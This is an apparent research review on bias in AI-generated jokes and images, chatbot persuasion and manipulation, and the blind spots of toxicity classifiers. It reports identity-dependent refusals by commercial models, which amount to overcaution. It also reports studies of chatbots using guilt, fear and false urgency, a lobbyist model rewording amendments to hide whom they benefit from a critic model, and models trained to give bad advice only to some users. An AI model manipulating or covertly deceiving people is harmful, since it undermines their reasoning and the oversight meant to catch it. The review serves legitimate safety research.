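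The researchers expected stereotyped and toxic punchlines to have high surprisal, because safety training should have made them improbable. Uncertainty did rise, from 2.74 for jokes without stereotypes to 2.91 for jokes with subtle stereotypes and 2.93 for those with strong ones. If these are natural logarithms, the increase is equivalent to choosing among about 19 equally likely tokens instead of 15 or 16. Stereotyped punchlines had higher surprisal than the others in the Llama and Mistral models (2.75 versus 2.65) but lower surprisal in the OLMo family (2.76 versus 2.83).

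Dogra and colleagues suggest that stereotypes are part of what the OLMo models learned about how jokes go, but the evidence is thin. Surprisal fell steadily only in the largest OLMo model and hardly changed in the middle one. The researchers also point out that stereotypes may be predictable in ordinary prose, and they did not measure surprisal in text that wasn't meant to be funny. The pattern for toxicity was different. Surprisal rose from 2.63 for non-toxic jokes to 3.19 for mildly toxic ones, then dropped to 2.81 for severely toxic ones.

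Higher uncertainty also has two possible explanations, which the averages can't distinguish. A stereotype might give a model more ways to continue the joke, as Dogra and colleagues propose, or the model might fall back on a stereotype when it has no strong candidate for the punchline.

### What human readers found funny

Software generated all of those funniness scores. To include human judgments, Dogra and colleagues used an existing set of news headlines that ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-Instruct had rewritten as satire. People had rated whether each rewrite was funny. A language model classified about 9% of the original headlines as stereotyped, compared with between 14% and 18% of the satirical versions.

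| Model that wrote the satire | Stereotyped share of headlines people found unfunny | Stereotyped share of headlines people found funny |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 15.8% | 20.5% |
| GPT-4 | 9.1% | 20.5% |
| Mistral-Instruct | 15.4% | 23.5% |

All three comparisons point the same way, but the samples are small, at 82, 94 and 99 headlines. In total, 25 of the 117 funny headlines were stereotyped, compared with 21 of the 158 unfunny ones. If the three sets were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in thirteen. They mostly reuse the same original headlines, so the evidence is weaker than that figure suggests.

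The toxicity ratings for the headlines are close to useless. The same language model rated more than 80% of the serious originals as toxic, perhaps because much of the news is grim, so it isn't surprising that it rated the satire as toxic too.

Ferguson, in *Disparagement humor*, reviews the main explanations for why people laugh at jokes that demean others, including the pleasure of feeling superior to the butt of the joke and the pleasure of seeing one's own group come out ahead. Both imply that the effect depends on who is listening. In many earlier studies, people rated hostile jokes funnier than harmless ones, but *Neural Correlates of Hostile Jokes* found no such difference in amusement. For sexist jokes, Weber, Klingelhoefer and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing sexism in comedy under the lens of social identity threat*, review research that consistently links sexist attitudes with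 finding the jokes funny. A humor scorer trained on one audience's votes would therefore reflect that audience's attitudes in its rankings.

### Telling a model not to offend

A developer's easiest remedy is to ask for clean jokes. Dogra and colleagues gave two of the models the same setups and told them to complete the joke "without being offensive".

| Model | Stereotyped, usual prompt | Stereotyped, non-offensive prompt | Toxic, usual prompt | Toxic, non-offensive prompt |
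|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 60.9% | 43.9% | 27.1% | 26.1% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 60.9% | 51.6% | 48.2% | 46.3% |

The researchers emphasize how much harm remained, and suggest that for many setups the models had no likely way to produce a punchline that was both funny and non-toxic. But a few words of instruction removed more than a quarter of Ministral's stereotyped jokes, which is a large reduction for such a small change. It is odd that the instruction hardly affected toxicity, which is closer to what people usually mean by "offensive". Either the models took "offensive" to mean stereotypes, or the toxicity ratings reflected something the instruction didn't change, such as dark subject matter in the setups.

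The comparison also lacks humor scores for the cleaner jokes, so it doesn't show whether the instruction made them any less funny.

### Refusing some jokes about groups and not others

Models can also refuse. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, asked five commercial models for jokes that one kind of person tells about another, then swapped the two. They combined 80 request templates with 33 identities and measured the gap between the two refusal rates:

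Asymmetric refusal rate = | RR(A→B) − RR(B→A) |

Claude 3.5 Haiku refused requests for a wealthy person's joke about a poor person 67.5 percentage points more often than the reverse. GPT-4o refused a White person's joke about a Black person 43.8 points more often than the reverse. Grok 4's gap was small for most pairs of groups but 25 points for White and Black people. On average, the models other than Grok refused 71% of requests for an American's joke about a Chinese person and 41% of requests for the reverse.

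GPT-4o also refused in different ways depending on the race of the speaker and the target. When a White speaker joked about a Black person, it flatly refused 62.7% of the requests. When a Black speaker joked about a White person, it flatly refused 25% and offered a substitute joke in 47.5% of cases.

Kim and colleagues regard this as a bias, because the models penalize the speaker's identity rather than the content of the joke. Many people would defend some of it, because they think it is worse to mock people with less power than oneself ("punching down") than people with more ("punching up"), and a human editor might draw the same line. In a second experiment, which supports their view, Kim and colleagues gave the models fixed jokes that didn't mention any group and asked whether the speaker's intention was malicious (+1), uncertain (0) or benign (−1). Claude's average rating was 0.77 higher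 when an able-bodied person told the joke to a disabled person than when the disabled person told it. Since the words were identical, the difference in ratings came from who told the joke to whom.

Some requests in the first experiment also made their purpose explicit, for example by asking for a joke that attacks someone for being stupid, whereas Dogra and colleagues used setups that looked harmless.

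### Making pictures funnier

The same thing happens in images. When Roger Saumure, Julian De Freitas and Stefano Puntoni asked ChatGPT to make a picture of a white man driving a car funnier, it changed him into an obese man in oversized glasses. They followed this up in *Humor as a window into generative AI bias* (Scientific Reports, 2025). According to PsyPost's *Scientists just found a novel way to uncover AI biases*, two assistants who didn't know the hypothesis entered 150 descriptions of everyday activities into ChatGPT, which wrote detailed instructions for the image generator DALL-E. The assistants then asked for a funnier version of each picture. They did all of this twice, producing 600 images.

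The researchers coded each image for race, gender, age, body weight and visual impairment. In the funnier versions, older people, people with high body weight and visually impaired people became more common, often as caricatures, while racial and gender minorities became less common. Saumure had expected the opposite for race and gender. She suggested that AI companies had overcorrected for the biases that attract political attention and neglected the rest.

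The original images were already skewed, with women in only about 10% of them and people with high body weight in none. The system therefore added every heavy person in the funnier set for the sake of the joke. The fall in depictions of minorities is ambiguous, because leaving a group out avoids caricaturing it but also makes it invisible.

The changes seemed to come mainly from DALL-E rather than from the written instructions that ChatGPT sent it. If so, a text filter between the two would have found little, even one designed to detect stereotypes. The study covered a single system, and companies have since replaced the image generators of that period, so the exact list of groups may have changed.

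Kim and colleagues found that text models often refused to write jokes at a fat person's expense when the request named the target. In the image study, the system added a target that the request hadn't named, which a filter that checks only requests can't catch.

### Whether people choose the stereotyped version

A person usually picks the final version, and that choice could correct for the generator's biases. *Stereotypes in Artificial Intelligence-Generated Content* (Gao, Xia and Zhong, 2025) tested whether it does, though with images in general rather than jokes. The researchers collected 1,110 images from ChatGPT, Midjourney and Canva and found that the tools reproduced and amplified stereotypes about sex and race. They then ran five experiments with 2,994 American adults, preregistering their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

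People were more likely to pick a stereotyped image when more of the available images were stereotyped. This was partly because they had more such images to choose from and partly because of their own biases. Making people aware of the stereotypes led them to avoid those they considered harmful, but not those they considered harmless.

That last result matters for humor because jokes easily make stereotypes look harmless. An editor choosing among five captions about absent-minded old people may notice the stereotype in all five and still see no reason to reject them. Gao and colleagues found that offering fewer stereotyped images reduced biased choices, which suggests that changing what the generator offers would work better than warning the person who chooses.

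### Whether such jokes do harm

Psychologists use the term "disparagement humor" for jokes that amuse by denigrating a social group. Ford (2016), in *Psychology behind the unfunny consequences of jokes that denigrate*, calls it paradoxical because it delivers a hostile message, such as one that demeans women, in a form that signals the message should not be taken seriously.

*Social Consequences of Disparagement Humor* (Ford and Ferguson, 2004) sets out prejudiced norm theory, the leading account of how jokes based on stereotypes could cause harm. According to the theory, a listener who finds the joke funny stops examining its content critically. If the joke seems acceptable in that setting, the listener also concludes that people there tolerate prejudice against the group. Ford explained in The Conversation that most prejudiced people hide their views for fear of criticism. Once they think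 others tolerate prejudice, they feel free to act on what they already believe. The theory doesn't predict that a joke will make an unprejudiced person prejudiced.

Discover's *NCBI ROFL* reprints the abstract of a 2008 study in which Ford and three colleagues had participants read sexist jokes, sexist statements that weren't jokes, or neutral jokes, and then asked how much they would donate to a women's organization. Hostile sexism, meaning open antagonism toward women, predicted how much they would donate only after they read the sexist jokes. If that result holds, the humor itself makes a difference, and a filter that blocks the blunt statement but passes the joke would let through the more harmful of the two.

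The theory also predicts that the effect depends on the joke's target. McLatchie and Thomae (2023) explain in *Sexist jokes don't appear to increase rape proclivity among men* that experiments have found the effect for groups toward which society's attitudes are mixed, such as Muslims and gay men. Experiments have not found it for terrorists or politicians, because people already feel free to criticize them and so have no suppressed prejudice for a joke to release.

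McLatchie and Thomae's own results are a reason for caution about this literature. An earlier study that Thomae co-wrote reported that men high in hostile sexism said they were more likely to commit a hypothetical rape after reading four sexist jokes. McLatchie and Thomae ran two preregistered replications with 530 men in total and found no such effect. Combining the original with the replications gave a Bayes factor of 0.04, which means that the data were about 25 times more probable if the jokes had no effect than if they had the effect first reported. These results undermine the most alarming claim about sexist jokes, but they don't test the donation result, which concerns a much milder behavior.

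Weber and colleagues tested another outcome in a preregistered experiment. They showed each of 384 people a clip of the comedian Anthony Jeselnik, just over a minute long, that was either sexist or offensive in other ways. The sexist clip did not substantially change how strongly viewers endorsed benevolent sexism, the patronizing belief that women need men's protection. But the theory requires an amused audience, and people in a pilot study had rated both clips only about 2.2 out of 5 for funniness.

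In the same experiment, women who saw the sexist clip reported slightly less interest in a leadership role, and men did not. *Just a joke?* describes four experiments on women's test performance after sexist stand-up comedy. Performance fell in two of them, and the other two gave mixed results. Overall, women who saw the sexist comedy scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower. In-Mind's *It's just a joke, right?*, a review for general readers, calls the effects of sexist humor small but meaningful, though the failed replications make "meaningful" less certain than "small."

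In *Ethnic Humor Around the World* (1990), the sociologist Christie Davies compared jokes about stupid people across many countries. The English told them about the Irish, the French about the Belgians, and Canadians about Newfoundlanders. The target was usually a neighboring group that resembled the joke-tellers and lived at the edge of their culture, and often wasn't the group they most disliked or feared. Davies concluded that people enjoy such jokes without believing them or hating their targets. He likened jokes to a thermometer because he thought they reflect the state of a society but don't control it.

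On this view, the joke about the drunk Irishman is a convention, like the absent-minded professor, and removing it would protect nobody. Davies's evidence is strongest against the idea that ethnic jokes express or create widespread hostility. It is weaker against prejudiced norm theory, which predicts a brief effect on a minority of listeners, too small to show up in a comparison of countries. It also does not show how the jokes affect their targets, though the experiments with women found modest effects.

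Davies's comparison of jokes to a thermometer assumes that jokes respond to their surroundings, and it was made about jokes that people chose to repeat to one another. A model trained on decades of Reddit posts can keep producing a stereotype after people have stopped telling the joke. The experiments on harm have a related limit, because they tested far less exposure than someone gets from seeing machine-written captions every day. McLatchie and Thomae's participants read five jokes, and Weber's viewers watched one short clip.

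## Persuasion that misleads without sounding hostile

A reader who knows the stereotype of the drunk Irishman can recognize it in a joke. A misleading sales pitch is harder to spot, because every sentence in it may be polite, relevant and even true, and the problem may be a fact the seller left out. To recognize the harm, a moderator needs a clear idea of how manipulation differs from ordinary persuasion, and often needs information that isn't in the text.

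### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion is any influence that aims to change what a person believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, distinguishes two forms. Rational persuasion is open about its goal and offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, so it succeeds only if the case withstands the listener's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens that scrutiny, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information.

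Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Someone can also manipulate without deceiving, for example by making a customer feel guilty for hesitating. Coercion differs from manipulation because it removes options. Nudging also differs because it changes how options are arranged, as when a canteen puts fruit at eye level.

Manipulation can do harm in two ways. Process harm comes from the manipulation itself, so it occurs whenever someone tries to undermine a person's reasoning, even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does and leaves them worse off. A filter that looks only for bad outcomes could therefore flag manipulation only after someone was hurt, while one that looks for manipulative tactics would also flag attempts that changed nothing.

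The word "deliberately" is hard to apply to a language model because it is unclear what a model intends. In their experiments, Akbulut and colleagues avoided this problem by counting manipulative tactics in the model's replies, regardless of what produced them.

### A polite conversation about a sleep tablet

Suppose Maya asks an online pharmacy's chatbot about a sleep tablet and mentions that she drives to work at six every morning. Akbulut and colleagues invented the tablet for their experiments, though this conversation is not from their study. The tablet puts 90% of users to sleep within 20 minutes, but 30% feel groggy for two or three hours the next morning. The pharmacy also sells a slower tablet with few side effects.

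| What the chatbot writes | What the pharmacy knows | How the sentence misleads |
|---|---|---|
| "Nine in ten people fall asleep within 20 minutes." | Three in ten are groggy the next morning. | Omission |
| "You'll be sleeping normally by the weekend." | No trial has shown this. | Misplaced certainty |
| "I can only hold this price while we're chatting." | The price is the same all month. | False urgency |
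| "You've been so patient. You deserve a proper rest." | Nothing that contradicts it. | It doesn't, by itself |

A toxicity filter would pass all four sentences. The first is true, and an honest pharmacist might use the same words before mentioning the grogginess and the slower tablet. The last is ordinary kindness, but it may lead Maya to treat a sales pitch as advice from someone on her side.

Maya suffers only process harm if she closes the chat without buying, but she also suffers outcome harm if she buys the tablet and drives to work half asleep. She could also end up groggy if the honest pharmacist told her about the risk and she took the tablet anyway, but that bad outcome would not involve manipulation.

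Warmth matters more in companion apps, where the product is a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner and the maker has a commercial reason to keep people talking. Suppose a user says goodnight and the chatbot replies, "Already? I'll just be here on my own, then." The reply uses guilt to discourage the user from leaving, though it contains no insult and makes no claim about a product. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) includes guilt, artificial bonding and lines such as "I worry about you" in its category of emotional manipulation.

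Some people want an affectionate companion, and a human friend might say much the same thing. The reply would be easier to defend if the chatbot dropped the subject when the user said goodnight again. A filter that checks only one message can't detect whether it did. Akbulut and colleagues name companionship and romance among the settings their experiments did not cover, so we can learn little from their results about people who have become attached to a chatbot.

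### What made political chatbots persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK and checked a very large number of chatbot claims about politics. *Science* published the study that year, but the figures below are from the preprint.

Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models and then rated it again. The researchers had told the model which side to argue for. They used 707 issues, balanced between left and right, and the conversations averaged nine minutes. They measured persuasion as the difference in average final rating between these participants and a control group that had no such conversation.

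The researchers also gave each model one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The basic instruction was to be as persuasive as possible, and it moved opinions by 8.34 points. Telling models to present plenty of facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.60 points, or 27% more. Some techniques from psychology did worse than the basic instruction, including moral reframing, which links a position to values the listener already holds. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

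Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and the researchers counted anything above 50 as accurate. 81% of the claims met that threshold. Instructing the most persuasive models to use facts made them less accurate.

| Model | Accurate claims when told to use facts | Accurate claims with other instructions |
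|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The March version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise. A model that has to keep producing evidence may run out of accurate claims, though the researchers did not test that explanation.

Two professional fact-checkers rated a sample of 198 messages, and their ratings correlated at 0.84 with the automated ones. All of those messages came from an older version of GPT-4o, so the check is less informative about the other models. The method also cannot detect omission, so a message with five true facts in favor of a policy and none against it would get a perfect score.

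### Choosing the most persuasive reply

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested single-objective selection, this time on real people. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a reward model, a version of GPT-4o that predicted how much a conversation would change a person's opinion. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one that the reward model rated most persuasive.

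With two open Llama models, this selection increased persuasion by 2.32 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. The smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, rose from about 6 points of persuasion to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with modest resources could therefore build a chatbot that persuades about as well as a leading commercial model from the previous year.

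Selection added only about 0.6 points for the commercial models. The researchers suggest that these models' candidate replies were too similar for selection by the reward model to make much difference. This explanation fits the formula from Shapira and colleagues.

Training the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations did not make them significantly more persuasive, but it raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 percentage points. Training on successful persuasion therefore does not always make a model less truthful, and the effect depends on the training method.

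The most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training moved opinions by 15.9 points. These chatbots made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims and 16.0% across the study. That is six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one.

The false claims may not have caused the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to use fabricated information, it did not become more persuasive. Across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. They conclude that the inaccuracy is probably a by-product, much like the false claims in the sales pitches that El and Zou studied.

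The fabrication test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. A model that made far more false claims might have persuaded more people or fewer. Even if the true claims were more convincing, a participant who came away believing six false ones was still misinformed.

### More manipulative tactics, but not always more persuasion

Fact-checking doesn't show whether a chatbot frightened someone or made them feel guilty. Akbulut and colleagues looked for these tactics directly in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025, for at least five exchanges.

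The experiments covered policy, finance and health. In the policy task, participants discussed questions such as whether the police should use live facial recognition in public places. In the finance task, they divided a hypothetical sum, such as $1,000, between two fictitious funds, one safe and one risky. In the health task, they compared two fictitious supplements.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to three conditions. In the "explicit steering" condition, they gave the model a hidden goal, such as making the participant favor the risky fund, and told it to use manipulative tactics. In the "non-explicit steering" condition, they gave the model the same kind of goal but told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. In the control condition, participants read information cards that also favored one side.

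Afterward, to back their choice, participants could give up part of a bonus for a donation to a campaign group or a trial of the supplement, or invest an extra bonus in their chosen funds. The table shows percentages calculated from the study's published counts. The "changed sides" rows include only people who at first disagreed with the side the model or the cards favored.

| Outcome | Cards | Model with a goal only | Model told to manipulate |
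|---|---|---|---|
| Changed sides: policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Changed sides: finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Changed sides: health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Committed money: policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Committed money: finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Committed money: health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In the policy and finance tasks, both versions of the chatbot changed more minds than the cards did. Telling the model to manipulate made a significant difference in the health task but not in the other two. The effect on money was statistically significant only in finance.

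A language model then searched the policy conversations for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, vilifying another group, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, and casting doubt on either the person's sources or their own perception. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the model given only a goal and an instruction not to deceive. A company that gives a chatbot a sales target and a rule against lying might therefore still get some manipulation.

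Instructing the model to manipulate people more than tripled the rate of these tactics, but the share of people who changed sides rose only from 46% to 49%, a difference that could easily be chance. This may be because some tactics backfire. People were less likely to move toward the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in conversations where it cast doubt on their sources or vilified a group.

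These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for multiple comparisons. The direction of cause is also unclear. Appeals to fear may put people off, but the model may also have used them when someone was already resisting. The outcome measure also weakens the link because it counts every change of mind, including those due to a good argument, and the model evidently persuaded people even when it used no manipulative tactics.

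Akbulut and colleagues sensibly conclude that how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how well those tactics work need separate tests. But their evidence for a weak link between the two comes entirely from the policy task, the only one in which they counted tactics. In the health task, telling the model to manipulate raised the share of people who changed sides from 41% to 55%. If the researchers had counted tactics there, the two measures might have risen together.

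The health result needs qualifying because participants found the chatbot repetitive and not very knowledgeable on health, while the cards, presented as reviews from other users, were unusually persuasive. Results also varied by country, with India differing significantly from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A safety test on American users may therefore be a poor guide to what the same chatbot does elsewhere.

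### When changing someone's mind is not a harm

These experiments are also evidence against treating persuasive chatbots as dangerous in themselves. Providing information was the most effective strategy that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, and most of the claims were accurate. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasion between conditions. Someone who changes their opinion after learning a relevant fact is reasoning well. Akbulut and colleagues cite similar results from the US, Canada and Poland, where chatbots persuaded voters by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

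Outcome harm requires the person to end up worse off, so a change of belief is not enough to establish it. Moving savings into a riskier fund might suit a 25-year-old but ruin someone about to retire. Akbulut and colleagues could not ethically cause serious losses, so they measured changes in belief and behavior as a stand-in for harm. They also suggest that the chatbot may have done well in finance because conversation helped people understand the details better than the cards did. If so, some of the largest effects in the study would be benefits.

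Both studies may also overstate the effects outside an experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and they doubt that many people would choose to sit through a long, fact-heavy political argument with a chatbot. However, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained a month later.

Rational persuasion depends on the listener's ability to examine the evidence, which weakens the case for these chatbots. Nobody can check 25 claims in nine minutes. If 38% of them are inaccurate, as they were for GPT-4o when it was told to use facts, the listener has little chance of telling which to discard. The models also argued for whichever side the researchers assigned, so even a list of true facts may have been one-sided. Campaign leaflets are one-sided too, but their readers know who printed them and why.

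The evidence supports concern about false claims, hidden goals and pressure that gets in the way of thinking, rather than about all persuasion. A filter that flagged every persuasive message would block a lot of honest advocacy.

### Misleading without a false statement

In *Language Models can Subtly Deceive Without Lying*, Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could mislead through word choice alone, without making a false claim that a fact-checker could find. The model played a corporate lobbyist proposing amendments to real US congressional bills. Each amendment had to benefit a particular company without making this obvious.

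*Deception in Reinforced Autonomous Agents* (2024), an earlier version of the paper by Dogra, Pillutla and colleagues, describes the method. Another language model, the critic, received the amendment and descriptions of 4 to 12 companies, and had to identify the company that would benefit most. If it chose correctly, the lobbyist model used the critic's explanation to plan a less obvious version. The lobbyist model had up to three attempts.

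One example used the fictitious Happyheart Corp., which develops stem cell treatments for heart disease. The lobbyist model's first draft directed research funding to cardiovascular disease, and the critic identified the company. The model then changed the wording to "regenerative medicines", a field that includes the company's treatments. The amendment still helped Happyheart and contained no false statements.

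With the largest model, Qwen 72B, in both roles, the critic identified the company 83.7% of the time on the first draft and about 41% of the time by the third. By the researchers' measure, the amendments still delivered 83.5% of the intended benefits by the third draft, down from 96.1% in the first. With the smallest Qwen model, the critic's success rate fell by only 13.8 points. The 2025 paper also reports that rewriting increased deception by up to 40 percentage points.

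Counting every wrong answer from the critic as a deception probably overstates how often the lobbyist model deceived it. The critic failed whenever it ranked a company other than the hidden beneficiary first, but an amendment that funds regenerative medicine might help several companies on the list, so some of its wrong answers may have been reasonable. On the other hand, the critic knew that there was a hidden beneficiary and had a short list of suspects, advantages that a legislator reading a long bill usually lacks.

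The study also did not test whether the wording would fool people. Human evaluators checked the quality of the amendments and the critic's explanations, but the lobbyist model was trying to deceive another language model. Research on euphemisms suggests that people are vulnerable to this kind of wording. *Controlling the narrative* reports that participants judged an action more favorably when its description used an agreeable term such as "enhanced interrogation" instead of "torture". A detailed description of the action reduced the effect but did not remove it.

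Participants considered both terms largely truthful and trusted people who used euphemisms more than people who lied. A speaker can therefore get some of the benefit of a lie with much less risk to their reputation. A company whose chatbot avoids false statements but uses euphemisms may attract few complaints, so a moderation system that relies on user reports would have few to act on.

### What the text does not show

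Someone with the pharmacy's records could easily judge Maya's conversation. A detector that receives only the text lacks three kinds of information.

To recognize misleading persuasion, a detector needs to know the relevant facts. A search engine could help check a claim about unemployment, but it may not show whether the pharmacy's price really changes tonight. Omissions are even harder to detect, because the detector has to know what an honest seller would have mentioned. Background information helped in the lobbying study, where a mid-sized critic's success rate fell from 62.1% to 49.5% when the researchers gave it only the companies' names, without descriptions of their businesses.

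Detecting misleading persuasion also requires knowing the speaker's goal. "You might prefer the faster tablet" could be disinterested advice or part of a plan to sell old stock. In their experiments, Akbulut and colleagues put the goal in the model's standing instructions. A company that runs a chatbot can read such instructions, but an outside auditor who sees only the replies cannot. Even the company might not find the goal there if the model learned it in training, as the models rewarded by simulated buyers and voters did.

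How much an omission matters also depends on the listener. Leaving out the grogginess might make little difference to someone with a free morning, but Maya drives at six. She mentioned this early in the conversation, so a filter that checks one reply at a time would miss it. Williams and colleagues trained a model that gave bad advice only to particular users, which an auditor posing as an average user would also miss.

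Language models can use context better than a keyword list can, but they are unreliable judges of manipulation. The model that Akbulut and colleagues used as a judge was right about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% of the time on difficult ones. Experts reviewed some of the difficult cases, and their agreement with the model was only slightly above chance, while their agreement with ordinary raters was no better than chance. Such cases may have no settled answer for a detector to learn. The figures of 30.3% and 8.8% are therefore estimates, and a different judge might have produced considerably different ones.

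Srivastav and colleagues tested judges on a broader set of "hidden intentions", their term for covert attempts to steer a user's beliefs or actions. They set up two small models to show one of ten such behaviors when a certain topic came up and to answer normally otherwise. The behaviors included undisclosed product promotion, false claims of expertise and emotional pressure. Ten language models then judged the replies without being told which behavior to look for.

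OpenAI's o3 missed 52% of the manipulative replies and wrongly flagged 3% of the normal ones. Claude Opus 4 missed only 2% but wrongly flagged 66%. The newer GPT-5.4, which the researchers tested separately, missed 27% and wrongly flagged 10%. Giving it definitions of all ten behaviors reduced its misses to 18% but raised its false alarms to 21%.

The ten behaviors include vague answers and excessive caution, which many people wouldn't call manipulation, so some of these errors may be disagreements about what the word means. But the test was easier than real moderation in some ways, because the manipulation was overt and each reply stood alone.

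Half of the replies in the test were manipulative. If only one in 100 were, a judge with GPT-5.4's original error rates would flag about 106 of every 1,000 replies, and about 99 of those flags would be false alarms. A human reviewer would have to check every flag to find the roughly seven correct ones, often without the pharmacy's records or the start of Maya's conversation.

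## What automated text filters miss

A reader would need the pharmacy's records to judge Maya's conversation, but only general knowledge to judge the pun about the Irishman and the "bar." Toxicity filters still miss a lot of harm that an ordinary reader could infer from the text alone, and they flag harmless remarks about the groups that harmful text targets. Both errors come largely from the comments that developers use to train the filters.

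### How a classifier learns the wrong cues

Training starts with a large set of comments that people have labeled toxic or not toxic. The classifier scores each comment, and the training program adjusts the classifier's internal weights to bring the score closer to the label. After many thousands of comments, the features that best predicted the labels carry the most weight. This procedure doesn't check whether a feature is the reason people found a comment toxic.

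Suppose a company trains a simple classifier on 10,000 comments from a forum with an anti-Irish streak, and 1,000 of them are hateful.

| Cue | Hateful comments that contain it | Harmless comments that contain it | Effect on the odds of hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slur | 400 of 1,000 | 36 of 9,000 | 100 times higher |
| The word "Irish" | 300 of 1,000 | 270 of 9,000 | 10 times higher |
| A warm word, such as "brave" | 10 of 1,000 | 450 of 9,000 | 5 times lower |

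The classifier starts with odds of 1 to 9 that any comment is hateful and multiplies them by the figure for each cue it finds. A slur alone raises the probability to 92%. "My Irish neighbor fixed my bike" gets 53%, above a threshold of 50%, because it contains the word "Irish". "How brave of the Irish lad to attempt long division" gets only 18%, because "brave" cancels most of the effect of "Irish". If the writer leaves out "Irish" because the previous comment already mentioned it, the same sneer gets 2%.

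Modern classifiers are neural networks that take word order and combinations into account, so they could learn that this use of "brave" is sarcastic. But they learn mainly from their errors, and once they can identify most hateful comments by slurs and group names, they have few errors left from which to learn anything subtler.

Real training data can be as lopsided as the invented forum. In two of the datasets that ElSherief and colleagues compared, about 70% and 74% of the hateful posts contained profanity. In another widely used dataset of social media posts, the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), more than 93% of posts that mention Jewish people are toxic, compared with about 45% of posts overall. The odds that a post is toxic are therefore roughly 16 times higher for posts that mention Jewish people than for posts overall. In their review of Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues recount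 that it scored "I am a gay man" as toxic in Jigsaw's own early tests.

### Two datasets with few slurs

*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen et al., 2022) gives examples of two errors that classifiers of the time could make. They could miss the harmful claim that some people were "bred to be good at sports and entertainment, but not much else", which contains no slur and sounds partly like praise. They could also flag the harmless statement "child abuse is wrong, racism is wrong, sexism is wrong", which is full of alarming words.

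The researchers built their dataset, also called ToxiGen, to remove those cues. They used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, to write 274,186 statements about 13 groups. Each group has roughly equal numbers of toxic and harmless statements, so its name doesn't predict the label, and 98.2% of the statements contain no profanity or slurs. Further training on ToxiGen improved existing classifiers by 7% to 19% on three collections of posts written by people, which supports the idea that a shortage of suitable examples caused some of the misses.

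Most of ToxiGen's labels come from the prompts, so a statement counts as toxic if GPT-3 generated it from a prompt of toxic examples. Human annotators checked a subset and labeled 94.5% of the toxic statements in it as hate speech.

Latent Hatred, a collection of hate-group tweets by ElSherief and colleagues, tests the same weakness on text that people wrote. Perspective was right 63.7% of the time when separating implicit hate from harmless tweets. Roughly two-thirds of the tweets were harmless, so a filter that passed everything would have done about as well. BERT, an early language model that the team trained on the dataset, reached 78.3%.

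Their best model still missed 23% of the stereotypes but only 9% of the ironic tweets, a category that includes demeaning humor. The 9% is probably too low. The team found only 134 ironic tweets at first and reached 797 by adding posts from other datasets and tweets that a classifier had picked out. They acknowledge that tweets a classifier can find may be easier for a classifier to recognize.

### Five commercial services

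Companies that buy moderation rarely train their own classifier. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five services these companies might have used: Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation API and Perspective. They sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024, using four datasets with roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. Each cell below gives the miss rate, then the false alarm rate.

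| Dataset | Amazon | Google | Microsoft | OpenAI | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (long, explicit) | 8% / 8% | 2% / 58% | 28% / 20% | 26% / 17% | 21% / 3% |
| HateXplain (short, explicit) | 20% / 44% | 4% / 77% | 10% / 61% | 9% / 41% | 21% / 42% |
| SBIC (real posts, often implicit) | 25% / 13% | 22% / 50% | 42% / 32% | 53% / 9% | 55% / 22% |
| ToxiGen (machine-written, implicit) | 52% / 7% | 36% / 39% | 64% / 16% | 33% or 54% / 6% | 75% / 1% |

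OpenAI's entry for ToxiGen has two miss rates because the published figures conflict. The paper reports a 33.2% miss rate and 70.3% accuracy, but with equal numbers of hateful and harmless statements, that accuracy implies a miss rate of about 54%.

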